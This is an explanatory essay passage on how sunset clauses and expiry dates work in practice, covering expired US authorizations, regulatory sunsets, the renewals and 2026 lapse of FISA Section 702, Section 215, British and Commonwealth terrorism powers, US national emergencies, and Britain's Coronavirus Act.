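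The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (final report, 28 August 2026) counts 1,447 authorizations that expired before the 2026 fiscal year and another 308 due to expire during it. Congress still provided $494 billion for that year that the office could match to 512 of the expired authorizations. The office counted far fewer expired authorizations in its reports for 2021 and 2023.

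| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Matched to funding | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,068 | 402 | $432 billion |
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

A program can continue for decades in this way.

1. Congress passes a law that creates the program and sets out what the agency may do. This law usually has no end date.
2. A provision in the same law, or in a later one, sets a level of funding up to, say, 2020.
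3. That provision expires at the end of 2020. The agency and its powers remain.
4. The appropriations committees put money for the program in the 2021 spending bill. House and Senate rules can block funding that lacks a current authorization, but Congress has often waived or suspended them.
5. The spending bill becomes law, and the agency spends the money lawfully.

Medical care for veterans is the usual example. Its main authorization expired in 1998, and Congress has gone on funding it every year.

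The $494 billion is therefore legal spending, and the appropriations committees consider it each year. But the committees that wrote the programs' rules, and are supposed to update them, no longer review the programs regularly. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, argues that restoring regular authorizations would make Congress take responsibility for that review again. The $494 billion figure doesn't show how many programs need more review. Some of the other 935 expired authorizations may also belong to active programs, because the Congressional Budget Office warns that they may receive money it has not identified.

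Other federal expiry dates do remove a power. The Congressional Research Service keeps a separate list of expiring health provisions, which includes agencies' authority to run pilot programs or collect fees. An agency must stop collecting a fee when its authority to do so expires, so the agency and everyone else who depends on the fee have reason to press for renewal before then.

The political scientists E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012) that expiring laws supply much of the congressional agenda, because members of both parties want to avoid blame for failing to act. The growing number of expired authorizations suggests that this pressure fades when voters wouldn't notice the effects of a missed deadline. Many of these sunset clauses are now in effect review clauses, and Congress has not carried out the reviews.

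### Regulations with an end date

Regulations are easier to renew than statutes, because the ministry or agency that wrote them can usually write them again. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most federal regulations expire on the first 1 April or 1 October that falls ten years or more after their registration. The Attorney-General can postpone the date, or set the same date for related regulations so that officials can review them together. A minister who wants to keep a regulation remakes it before it expires.

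Remaking a regulation gives parliament a chance to reject it that a simple extension would not, because a remade regulation counts as new and either house can strike down most new regulations within a limited period. The minister needs no majority to remake it, so opponents must organize a vote to stop it. This keeps useful regulations from lapsing through parliamentary delay, but the effect of the expiry date then depends mostly on how critically a department examines its own work.

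Some German states set a stricter general limit of five years for both statutes and regulations. Shorter terms require more decisions each year. A government with 1,000 regulations would have to decide on 200 a year under a five-year limit, 100 under a ten-year limit and about 83 under the 12-year interval that Texas uses for agencies. Officials who face 200 decisions a year are more likely to renew in batches.

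*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examined nine countries and the European Union. It found that general time limits were rare. Only American states had comprehensive schemes, and most of those covered agencies. Expiry dates in individual laws were spreading, but legislators added them mainly because they were unsure what a policy would do or wanted to win approval for controversial bills. Countries that worked hardest to cut regulation used other tools, such as targets for reducing the cost of paperwork.

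Wegrich and colleagues concluded that sunset and review clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. They explain that although expiry formally gives the advantage to a law's opponents, the approaching date also alerts everyone who wants to keep the regulation. The labor ministry, inspectors and unions, for example, all know a factory safety rule in detail and have worked together for years. Their only opponent may be a small office in charge of cutting regulation in general, with no expert knowledge of factories and no allies who care about that rule.

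Review clauses had the same weakness. Evaluations usually asked whether a regulation achieved its purpose, such as fewer accidents, and ministries are well prepared to answer that question. Wegrich and colleagues therefore wanted every evaluation to also count the costs to businesses and citizens, and wanted a strong central office to make that case. They relied on earlier research and on how the clauses had spread, so they explain why reviews might change little but don't measure how many rules lapsed. Five-year limits were still fairly new in Germany when they wrote.

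Their remedy suits governments that want less regulation. It would be a poor test for a rule meant mainly to protect people who cannot pay for protection, because the costs of such a rule are often easier to measure than its benefits.

In *New Directions for Israel's Regulation Policy*, a proposal from the Kohelet Policy Forum, a think tank that favors freer markets, Klein (2024) also concludes that expiry dates alone don't make governments reassess regulations. Many regulations are vital, so a government without the means to review them enacts them again. Klein thinks expiry leads to a real reassessment only if politicians will spend time and political capital on it and an expert body has the staff to do the work. Tennessee's nearly automatic extensions fit this view.

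Under Klein's proposal, most renewals would be routine. A public authority would look two years ahead, pick some of the regulations due to expire and study them thoroughly. The rest would continue unchanged until their next expiry date. Separately, any member of the Knesset could propose cancelling a regulation, which would then end unless the Knesset rejected the proposal by the end of its session. The regulation's defenders would therefore have to act, but only after a member had raised a specific objection.

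A new committee of government and opposition members would also examine regulations, and any decision would need votes from both sides. It could consider how well a regulation worked but could not reopen the policy behind it. Klein concedes that this limit would reduce political influence but not remove it. His scheme concentrates effort where a problem is likely, but under its cancellation rule, a busy Knesset could lose a good regulation by failing to reach a vote, and a member with a grudge could propose cancelling dozens at once.

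### When a missed review ends the rule

Expiry can also depend on whether a review took place. In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under which most of its regulations would have expired unless the department assessed them about every ten years. Older regulations would have had a five-year grace period. The next administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, before it took effect.

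Such a scheme would attach a consequence to the kind of deadline that British departments often miss. But much of the harm would fall on people who weren't responsible for the delay. If officials ran out of time to review a rule on the safety of hospital equipment, patients would lose its protection, while the officials might suffer only embarrassment.

A presidential order of April 2025, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, directed a group of energy and environmental agencies to add expiry dates to many of their existing regulations. These would end after about a year unless the agency invited public comment and found good reason to extend them, for up to five years at a time. New regulations of the same kind would last no more than five years.

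Under such a scheme, an agency that wants to get rid of a rule can let it expire. Ordinary repeal would require it to propose the change, answer objections and give reasons that a court could examine. Expiry dates are meant to restrain officials, but here they would let officials who dislike a law's protections remove them with less scrutiny. The same danger would arise if the protector's floor lapsed whenever some body failed to confirm it, since that body could remove a protection without having to defend the decision.

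*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a scheme with a milder default. Federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them, when much of the evidence does not yet exist, and they seldom check the estimates later. Manns would have an independent reviewer recalculate the costs and benefits of economically significant regulations at regular intervals. He considers giving this job to Congress's audit office or a new agency, among other options, but prefers the inspectors general, the watchdogs that already work inside each agency.

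If the reviewer found that a regulation did more harm than good, the agency would have to withdraw it, change it or justify it again with updated figures. The name is slightly misleading, because the regulation would have no fixed end date and would be at risk only after an adverse finding. A late review would therefore leave the regulation in force, whether it was good or bad.

Manns's scheme is therefore safer than automatic expiry for rules that protect people, but it does less to stop an agency that is determined to keep a rule. The agency could answer an unfavorable finding with optimistic new figures, as it may have done when it issued the regulation. An inspector general also works alongside the officials under review, though with some legal independence from them.

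Manns suggests a pilot study before extending the scheme across the government. A good pilot could randomly choose which eligible regulations the inspectors reviewed, then compare how many of the reviewed and unreviewed regulations agencies withdrew or changed over the following years. That would avoid the main weakness of the Israeli count, in which the laws given expiry dates would often have ended anyway.

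## Surveillance and counter-terrorism powers

After a terrorist attack, legislatures often give police and intelligence agencies new powers with an expiry date. It is then hard to let these powers lapse, because the agencies that want a renewal hold most of the evidence in secret, and few legislators want to risk voting against a power shortly before another attack. The best-documented case is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress renewed three times and then let lapse in June 2026.

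### How Section 702 works

Congress passed FISA in 1978 after revelations that agencies had spied on civil rights activists and political opponents. Under the law, the government had to show a special court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized surveillance without the court's approval. Journalists exposed the program in 2005, and the government asked Congress to loosen the law. Congress passed a temporary act in August 2007, which expired the following February, and then enacted Section 702 in July 2008.

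The program runs in yearly cycles.

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification, which sets out the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for collecting, keeping and searching it.
2. The court approves the certification for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The agencies choose their targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad, and require American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.
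4. The agencies store what they receive, including messages between the targets and Americans.
5. The FBI and other agencies can search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant.

Most of the argument over renewal is about step 5. Supporters say the agencies are allowed to use information they have lawfully collected, and that agents usually run these searches too early in an investigation to show a court probable cause. Opponents say the searches get around the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

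### What three renewals changed

| Renewal | Term | Limits | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Five years | None | None |
| January 2018 | Six years | FBI needs a court order to read the results of some searches about Americans in ordinary criminal cases | None of note |
| April 2024 | Two years | FBI needs a supervisor's or lawyer's approval and a written reason to search for an American; no searches solely for evidence of crime, with exceptions | Drug trafficking; more kinds of company; vetting of foreigners traveling to the US |

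The 2018 renewal also required agencies to notify Congress before restarting the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and the 2024 renewal banned this collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

The court-order rule of 2018 shows how little a limit in a renewal bill can achieve. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) told a Senate committee that the FBI never complied with the rule in the six years it was in force. Goitein directs a program at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, but she based much of her testimony on government reports and court opinions. The 2024 renewal replaced the rule with the ban on searches made solely to find evidence of crime.

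That renewal also overrode a 2023 appeal court ruling that Section 702 did not cover a certain unnamed company, which the New York Times reported was a data center. Congress widened the law to cover any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with a few exceptions such as homes and restaurants. The digital rights group EFF calls this one of the renewal's worst expansions. Because of the expiry date, the renewal bill had to pass, and the government used it to gain the coverage the court had refused.

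Reported FBI searches for Americans' data fell from up to 3.4 million in 2021 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The counting method also changed, but the fall is too large for that to explain. Much of the fall came before the 2024 renewal, after the FBI changed its systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. The approaching expiry date may have encouraged this change, as with the American agencies that reported "cleaning shop" before a review, but the FBI was also under pressure from the court. Goitein adds that most of the 2024 reforms put into law what the FBI was already doing.

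The last part of the fall is doubtful because in 2024 the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had been using a filtering tool to find Americans' messages without recording the searches, so nobody knows the true total for that year. Meanwhile, the program grew from 89,138 targets in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024, by Goitein's figures, and to 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The number of targets nearly quadrupled under a law whose renewals Congress presented largely as reforms.

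### How the law lapsed in 2026

The two-year term agreed in 2024 was the shortest in any renewal, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. Its expiry date was 20 April 2026. The White House wanted another 18 months without changes, but in April Republican defections in the House of Representatives defeated both that plan and a five-year extension (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Congress then passed a stopgap, *H.R. 8322* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which moved the expiry date to 30 April.

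On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), the bill would have increased the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written reasons for searches about Americans. It would also have banned a central bank digital currency, an unrelated measure that a group of House Republicans wanted. The Senate majority leader said he would not support that version, and the bill failed.

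The next day the House passed a second stopgap, for 45 days, by 261 votes to 111. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long wanted a warrant requirement, backed the extension after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for publication of a secret court opinion within 15 days. The judge had written the opinion on 17 March, when the court approved the program for another year, and had found serious problems with the agencies' filtering tools. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the opinion was still unpublished in late September, after both the 15 days and a separate legal deadline had passed.

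In early June leaders seemed close to a three-year deal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who normally support the program refused to renew it while he was the choice (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). Seven Senate Republicans also voted to block debate on the renewal (Bullis, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*, 2026). Both chambers tried and failed several times to extend the law in the second week of June. Members left Washington on 11 June, and the repeal took effect the next day.

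This was closer to an accidental lapse than to a deliberate decision to end the power. The House had voted for a three-year renewal six weeks earlier, and most of those who changed their minds objected to Trump's appointment of Pulte, not to the power. But the dispute over warrants had already used up two months and two stopgap extensions. Without it, the law would have been renewed before Trump named Pulte.

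### The savings clause

The collection continued after 12 June because the 2008 act contains a savings clause, which keeps existing court approvals and instructions to companies valid until they expire. The court's yearly approval dates from 17 March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the old rules, including the court's oversight and the companies' protection from lawsuits, still apply to these orders.

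Companies could still challenge the orders, but they would probably lose. One company resisted a directive that the government had issued before the temporary act of 2007 expired. In 2008 the court held that similar wording kept the directive in force after the expiry and preserved the court's jurisdiction. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

The savings clause for Section 702 preserves much more than the one in the Texas sunset act, which protects only past decisions. The court approves categories of intelligence rather than named people, so on the ordinary reading the agencies can keep adding targets under the old approval. If the power expired, the fall-back for the first nine months was therefore the same program.

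After March 2027 the fallback becomes much stricter. The government would generally have to apply for a court order against each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. There are about 350,000 targets, so it could replace only a small part of its current collection this way.

The savings clause probably made the lapse easier to accept. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), said the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. Members who wanted a warrant requirement could vote against an extension without being blamed for an immediate loss of intelligence. Under a harsher fall-back, they would have had to give way or take that blame, much like Romer and Rosenthal's voters when their schools might close.

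The clause also lets the government choose when the power ends in practice. The court approved the certification about a month before the law was due to expire in April, so the agencies gained most of a year. The same thing could have happened in 2024, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* had pointed out. The delay is tolerable because no approval lasts longer than a year. If approvals could last 20 years, officials could obtain one just before the law expired and ignore the date. A protector's savings clause would need a similar cap, or the protector could issue long-lasting inspection orders to every community just before its inspection power ended.

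A lapse can also push surveillance into places where the law is weaker. On 6 June the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the Secretary of State to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. FISA does not cover most collection outside the United States, so the agencies need no approval from its court for that work. If they moved some of their surveillance abroad, it would continue after the statute expired, with fewer checks.

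### The attempt to restore Section 702

The dispute over Pulte delayed renewal through the summer. According to ABC News' *Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026), Pulte became acting director on 19 June, and Trump cancelled a confirmation hearing for the permanent nominee, Jay Clayton, which the Senate then held in July. Clayton was in office by September, but Congress had still not restored the law.

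In November the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and supporters of the program want to renew it before the new members arrive. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress has used the defense bill this way before, to move the expiry date from December 2023 to April 2024 (Citizens for Renewing America, *FACT SHEET*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports renewal this year because, he said, next year it would be "a very different 702". Wyden opposes renewal without major reform and says he has never felt so close to getting it (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

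A coalition of 27 groups wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November to oppose using the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reported no decision.

Both sides are behaving as the theory of fall-backs predicts. When the new Congress meets, the 17 March deadline will be close, and reformers will fear the fall-back of individual court orders much less than the government does. Supporters therefore want to settle the matter while they still control the proposal, and a defense bill lets them offer it to members in a package that few will reject.

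### Section 215 and the telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 also let the FBI obtain "any tangible things", such as business records, that were relevant to a terrorism or intelligence investigation. It was one of 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed Section 215 until 2009 and let companies that received an order challenge it in court.

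Two months later, the FISA court accepted the government's argument that the telephone records of nearly everyone in the country were relevant, because investigators might need to search them later. Phone companies then sent the NSA daily records of who had called whom, when and for how long. Congress renewed Section 215 unchanged in 2010 and 2011, when the public and many members did not know about the program. In 2011 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee did not give other members a Justice Department document that described the program.

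Government lawyers later argued that Congress had approved the court's secret interpretation by renewing the section, and a FISA judge accepted the argument in 2013. The expiry date was meant to let legislators correct a mistake, but the uninformed renewals helped make the mistake look lawful.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the order to one phone company. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded that the program had no sound legal basis. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorize the program. It also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the government's reading of Section 215 by renewing it, because legislators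 and the public had had no proper chance to discuss that reading.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire on 1 June 2015. It lapsed for a day, and on 2 June Congress restored it but banned the bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA had to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for those connected with a particular number. The expiry date mattered because the government could not wait for the scandal over bulk collection to fade, as it might have done with a permanent law.

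The lapse in March 2020 was less deliberate. Both chambers passed renewal bills that spring, but the bills differed, and the House dropped the renewal after President Trump threatened a veto. The law went back to its narrower pre-Patriot Act wording, which covers only records from businesses such as hotels and car rental companies. A savings clause keeps the broader power available for investigations that began, and offenses that took place, before the expiry date. Unlike Section 702's savings clause, it has no end date, so investigators can still use the power in a long-running inquiry into a terrorist group.

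### Britain's temporary laws

In November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within about a week Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It banned the Irish Republican Army, let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The powers lasted six months unless Parliament renewed them, and from 1976 it renewed them every year.

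Successive governments renewed the powers for over 25 years. Parliament replaced the act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and extended it to international terrorism in 1984. For much of this time the Labour opposition voted against renewal, but the government's majority always carried it. Members voted on an order that they could accept or reject but not amend, so a member who objected to a single power could oppose it only by voting against all of them.

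Independent reviewers also had little immediate effect. Viscount Colville recommended in 1987 that Parliament abolish exclusion orders. Ministers kept them until a new Labour government let the power lapse in 1998, during the Northern Ireland peace process. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the other powers permanent and applied them to terrorism for any cause.

After September 2001, Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if they could not deport them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in December 2004 that this was discriminatory and disproportionate. The ruling left the law in force, but the detention power was due to lapse in March 2005, and ministers chose not to seek renewal. Parliament passed a replacement just before the deadline, after a sitting of more than 30 hours.

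The replacement let ministers impose control orders, such as long curfews and bans on meeting certain people. These were milder than prison but also applied to British citizens. Parliament renewed them unchanged every year until 2011, while the courts shortened the curfews and required ministers to disclose more of the case to the suspect. A coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats then replaced them with terrorism prevention and investigation measures, which could last no more than two years and could not force a suspect to move to another town. Parliament allowed forced moves again in 2015 and raised the limit to five years in 2021. It made both changes through ordinary acts, not through the renewals of 2016 and 2021, which each extended the power by five years. The present term ends in mid-December 2026.

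The clearest British example of a power being narrowed is detention before charge. In 2005 the House of Commons refused to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days and settled on 28. Parliament had to renew the 28-day limit each year, or it would return to 14 days. The coalition government renewed it for only six months in 2010 and let it lapse in January 2011. Police had held nobody for more than 14 days since 2007. Ministers risked little by letting the longer limit lapse, because police could still hold suspects for 14 days.

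### Canada and Australia

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 let police arrest a person without a warrant to prevent a suspected terrorist act. A judge could then impose conditions on the person for up to a year. The act also let judges compel witnesses to answer questions in an investigation. Both powers were due to expire after five years.

In February 2007 Canada's minority Conservative government asked the House of Commons to extend two counter-terrorism powers, preventive arrest and investigative hearings, and members refused by 159 votes to 124. Many who voted no were Liberals, whose party had written the law while in government. The powers expired even though a parliamentary subcommittee had recommended extending them. Police had never used preventive arrest.

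Parliament restored both powers in April 2013, six years after they lapsed and days after the Boston Marathon bombing, with a new five-year expiry date. In 2015 it lowered the threshold for preventive arrest and raised the maximum detention from three days to seven. In 2019 it raised the threshold and abolished the compelled hearings.

In 2003, Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency power to question people who might know about a terrorism offence, and to detain them for up to a week, even if nobody suspected them of a crime. The powers were due to expire in 2006. A parliamentary committee recommended extending them for about five years, but Parliament extended them for ten. By 2010 the agency had obtained 16 warrants for questioning and none for detention.

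In 2012 Bret Walker, Australia's first Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, recommended repealing the detention power. Parliament renewed it in 2014 anyway, and again as later deadlines approached. Parliament repealed it in December 2020, but the same act extended questioning beyond terrorism to espionage and foreign interference and lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to widen the questioning power further and remove its expiry date.

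### The outcomes compared

The table puts the main decisions into the six categories used for state agencies. Several decisions changed a power in both directions.

| Power | Year | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | 2012 | Renewed unchanged | Five more years |
| Section 702 | 2018 | Narrowed | The FBI ignored the main limit |
| Section 702 | 2024 | Narrowed and widened | More checks on searches, more companies and purposes |
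| Section 702 | 2026 | Lapsed by accident | Collection continues until March 2027 |
| Other Patriot Act provisions | 2006 | Made permanent | 14 of 16 provisions |
| Section 215 | 2006 | Narrowed | Companies could challenge orders |
| Section 215 | 2010, 2011 | Renewed unchanged | Bulk collection still secret |
| Section 215 | 2015 | Narrowed | Bulk collection ended |
| Section 215 | 2020 | Lapsed by accident | Old investigations may still use it |
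| British exclusion orders | 1998 | Retired | Dropped at a yearly renewal |
| Other British powers of 1974 | 2000 | Made permanent and widened | Terrorism for any cause |
| British indefinite detention | 2005 | Narrowed | Control orders, which also covered citizens |
| British 28-day detention | 2011 | Retired | Limit returned to 14 days |
| British control orders | 2011 | Narrowed | Time limit and no forced moves |
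| The measures that replaced them | 2016, 2021 | Renewed unchanged | Five more years each time |
| Canadian preventive arrest | 2007 | Retired | Restored in 2013 |
| Australian questioning and detention | 2006, 2014 | Renewed | Ten-year term, then later dates |
| Australian detention | 2020 | Retired | Questioning widened in the same act |

A table of turning points makes expiry look more effective than it was. If it listed every yearly vote in Britain, unchanged renewals would far outnumber the other entries.

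### What separates the narrowings

Legal scholars disagree about how much expiry dates achieve. Gersen expected legislators to reconsider temporary terrorism laws once fear had faded. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, doubted that they would, because at renewal they would still fear blame and the government would still control secret information. Ip (2013), in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation*, compared several countries and found a mixed record, with some expiry dates leading to real changes. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2012), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, thought the Australian clauses had prompted too little scrutiny, partly because a ten-year term is so long.

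Berman's account closely fits the 2010 and 2011 renewals of Section 215. But all three works appeared before Snowden's leak, and Congress narrowed the section two years after it. Legislators' incentives had changed because the government no longer controlled the information.

Snowden also revealed how the NSA used Section 702, but Congress left the core of that program alone, so a leak by itself is not enough to make Congress curb a power. Congress may have treated the two programs differently because the watchdog that found the phone records program useless reported in 2014 that Section 702 had been valuable. If so, Congress did roughly what Gersen hoped and used evidence to separate a useful power from a useless one, but it got that evidence only after an illegal disclosure.

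Court rulings had the most direct effect. They preceded the end of British indefinite detention and of bulk collection, and in both cases the approaching expiry date forced legislators to respond within months. But legislators can also use a must-pass renewal to overturn a ruling, as Congress did with a ruling on which companies Section 702 covers.

Divided majorities made lapses possible in Canada in 2007 and in the United States in 2020 and 2026. The changes in Britain in 1998 and 2011 followed elections that brought in a government less attached to the old policy. A British government with a secure majority never lost a yearly renewal of the 1974 powers. An expiry date gives opponents the advantage only where the government cannot pass the renewal alone.

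Independent reviewers were slow to get results. Exclusion orders ended eleven years after Colville advised against them, and Australia repealed its detention power eight years after Walker advised against it. In both cases, legislators renewed the power in the meantime. The reviewers may still have mattered, because they had a worked-out case ready when the politics changed.

The powers that legislators gave up completely were also idle. Canadian police had never used preventive arrest, the Australian agency had never used its detention power, and British police had stopped using the extra 14 days. Exclusion orders had also fallen out of use by 1998. Expiry dates seem to have been good at removing idle powers, which is worth doing because a later government might use them. Congress and Parliament at most trimmed the powers in daily use, and usually only after a scandal or a defeat in court.

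These cases are not a random sample. Scholars and journalists write about controversial powers, and controversy makes a power more likely both to have an expiry date and to be narrowed. The 14 Patriot Act provisions that became permanent in 2006 have attracted far less attention than the phone records program, so a reader of the literature could easily conclude that expiry dates lead to reform more often than they do. Readers could also make the opposite error, because there is little to write about when a power lapses quietly. Goitein points out that few American surveillance powers have an expiry date, as Section 702 does, and an agency that loses one power can often turn to another that never comes up for renewal.

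## Emergency powers and United Nations mandates renewed at fixed intervals

Most surveillance powers come up for renewal every few years, but some other powers come up much more often. US presidents must renew each national emergency every year, and Congress is supposed to consider ending each one every six months. Britain's 2020 pandemic law required a vote every six months, and the United Nations Security Council decides once or twice a year whether to renew some of its peacekeeping missions. These cases show whether frequent decisions make renewal less routine.

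### National emergencies in the United States

A president who declares a national emergency gains access to more than 130 powers under other laws, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet by the watchdog group POGO. These powers include freezing foreign property and blocking trade. Until 1976 no general rule ended emergencies. In the early 1970s senators set up a committee to study the effects of ending the one emergency they knew about, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found four in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress ended them all in 1976 and put three limits on new ones.

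1. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.
2. Congress could end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature.
3. Every six months, each chamber must meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

Congress could originally end an emergency by majority vote, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a deportation case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a vote that bypasses the president. Thallam (2025) told a Senate committee that Congress must now follow the same procedure to end an emergency as to pass a new statute. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump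 vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

Congress has mostly ignored the six-monthly review. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee twice considered President Carter's emergency over Iran and both times decided against ending it. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, had led the committee that drafted the original bill. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until the 2005–2006 Congress, when a member introduced a resolution to end an emergency. By the start of 2005, the Iran emergency alone had lasted 50 six-month periods.

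The House and Senate now treat the duty as optional. They may vote every six months if a member introduces a resolution, but the emergency continues if they do nothing. In effect the duty is a review clause, which can go unmet, as happened when British departments missed their own deadlines.

By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to. Dayton is more hopeful in *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System*, noting that Congress has acted with support from both parties in nearly every case since it began reviewing emergencies in 2019. But Trump's use of an emergency to pay for a border wall revived Congress's interest, which the six-month timetable had failed to do for decades.

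### What the yearly expiry achieved

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every emergency since 1979, with its status in June 2026. The first 33 entries are the emergencies that presidents declared up to 14 September 2001.

| What had happened by June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| A president revoked it | 22 |
| Still in force | 9 |
| Lapsed because the president did not renew it | 1 |
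| Status unclear | 1 |

One emergency, over Russian uranium, lapsed in 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a new one protecting the same property. The status of a 1980 emergency over Iran is unclear because no president seems to have ended or renewed it.

The yearly date still had some effect. Presidents issued eight of the 22 revocations on an emergency's anniversary or in the week before it, and fewer than one would have fallen in that period if the timing had been random. The deadline evidently makes officials ask whether they still need an emergency. But five of the eight orders also created or amended another emergency on related matters. The order that ended the Taliban emergency in July 2002, for example, amended the broader terrorism emergency of September 2001.

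A president who wants to keep an emergency in force can easily renew it. In 2024, the president renewed the emergency of 14 September 2001 for another year on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues", according to U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. The oldest emergency still in force is the one Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025). Around 40 emergencies were in force when Trump's second term began in January 2025, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a more recent total of 48.

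Presidents have also declared emergencies to get around expiry dates that Congress set. Six of the 33 emergencies are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Congress had repeatedly let the law authorizing export controls expire, and each time the president declared an emergency to keep the controls going. The 2001 emergency is still in force, although Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018. A sunset clause does little to limit a power if the person who holds it can get the same power from another law.

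### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in about four days in March 2020. The act let police, immigration officers and public health officers detain, for up to 14 days, anyone they had reasonable grounds to suspect of being infectious, and let ministers ban gatherings. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) examined the act's safeguards in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, written for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad.

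1. The temporary parts of the act would expire after two years.
2. Ministers could move the date for any part, to end it early or to keep it longer.
3. Every two months, ministers reported on how they had used the powers.
4. Every six months, the House of Commons debated a motion that the temporary provisions "should not yet expire". If members rejected it, ministers had to end the provisions within 21 days.

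Members never rejected the motion. The first debate, in September 2020, lasted just over 90 minutes, and the motion passed by 330 votes to 24. As with the yearly votes on Britain's anti-terrorism powers, members could only accept or reject all the powers together. A member who objected to the detention power would also have had to vote against court hearings by video.

Ministers ended parts of the act before they expired. In December 2020 they dropped provisions for England, which they had never brought into force, that would have let one doctor instead of the usual two authorize the detention of a mental health patient. They ended a larger group in July 2021, and late that year they gave up the powers to detain potentially infectious people and ban gatherings in England. Most of the remaining provisions expired on schedule in March 2022, though ministers kept a few, including the one for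 video hearings, for up to six more months.

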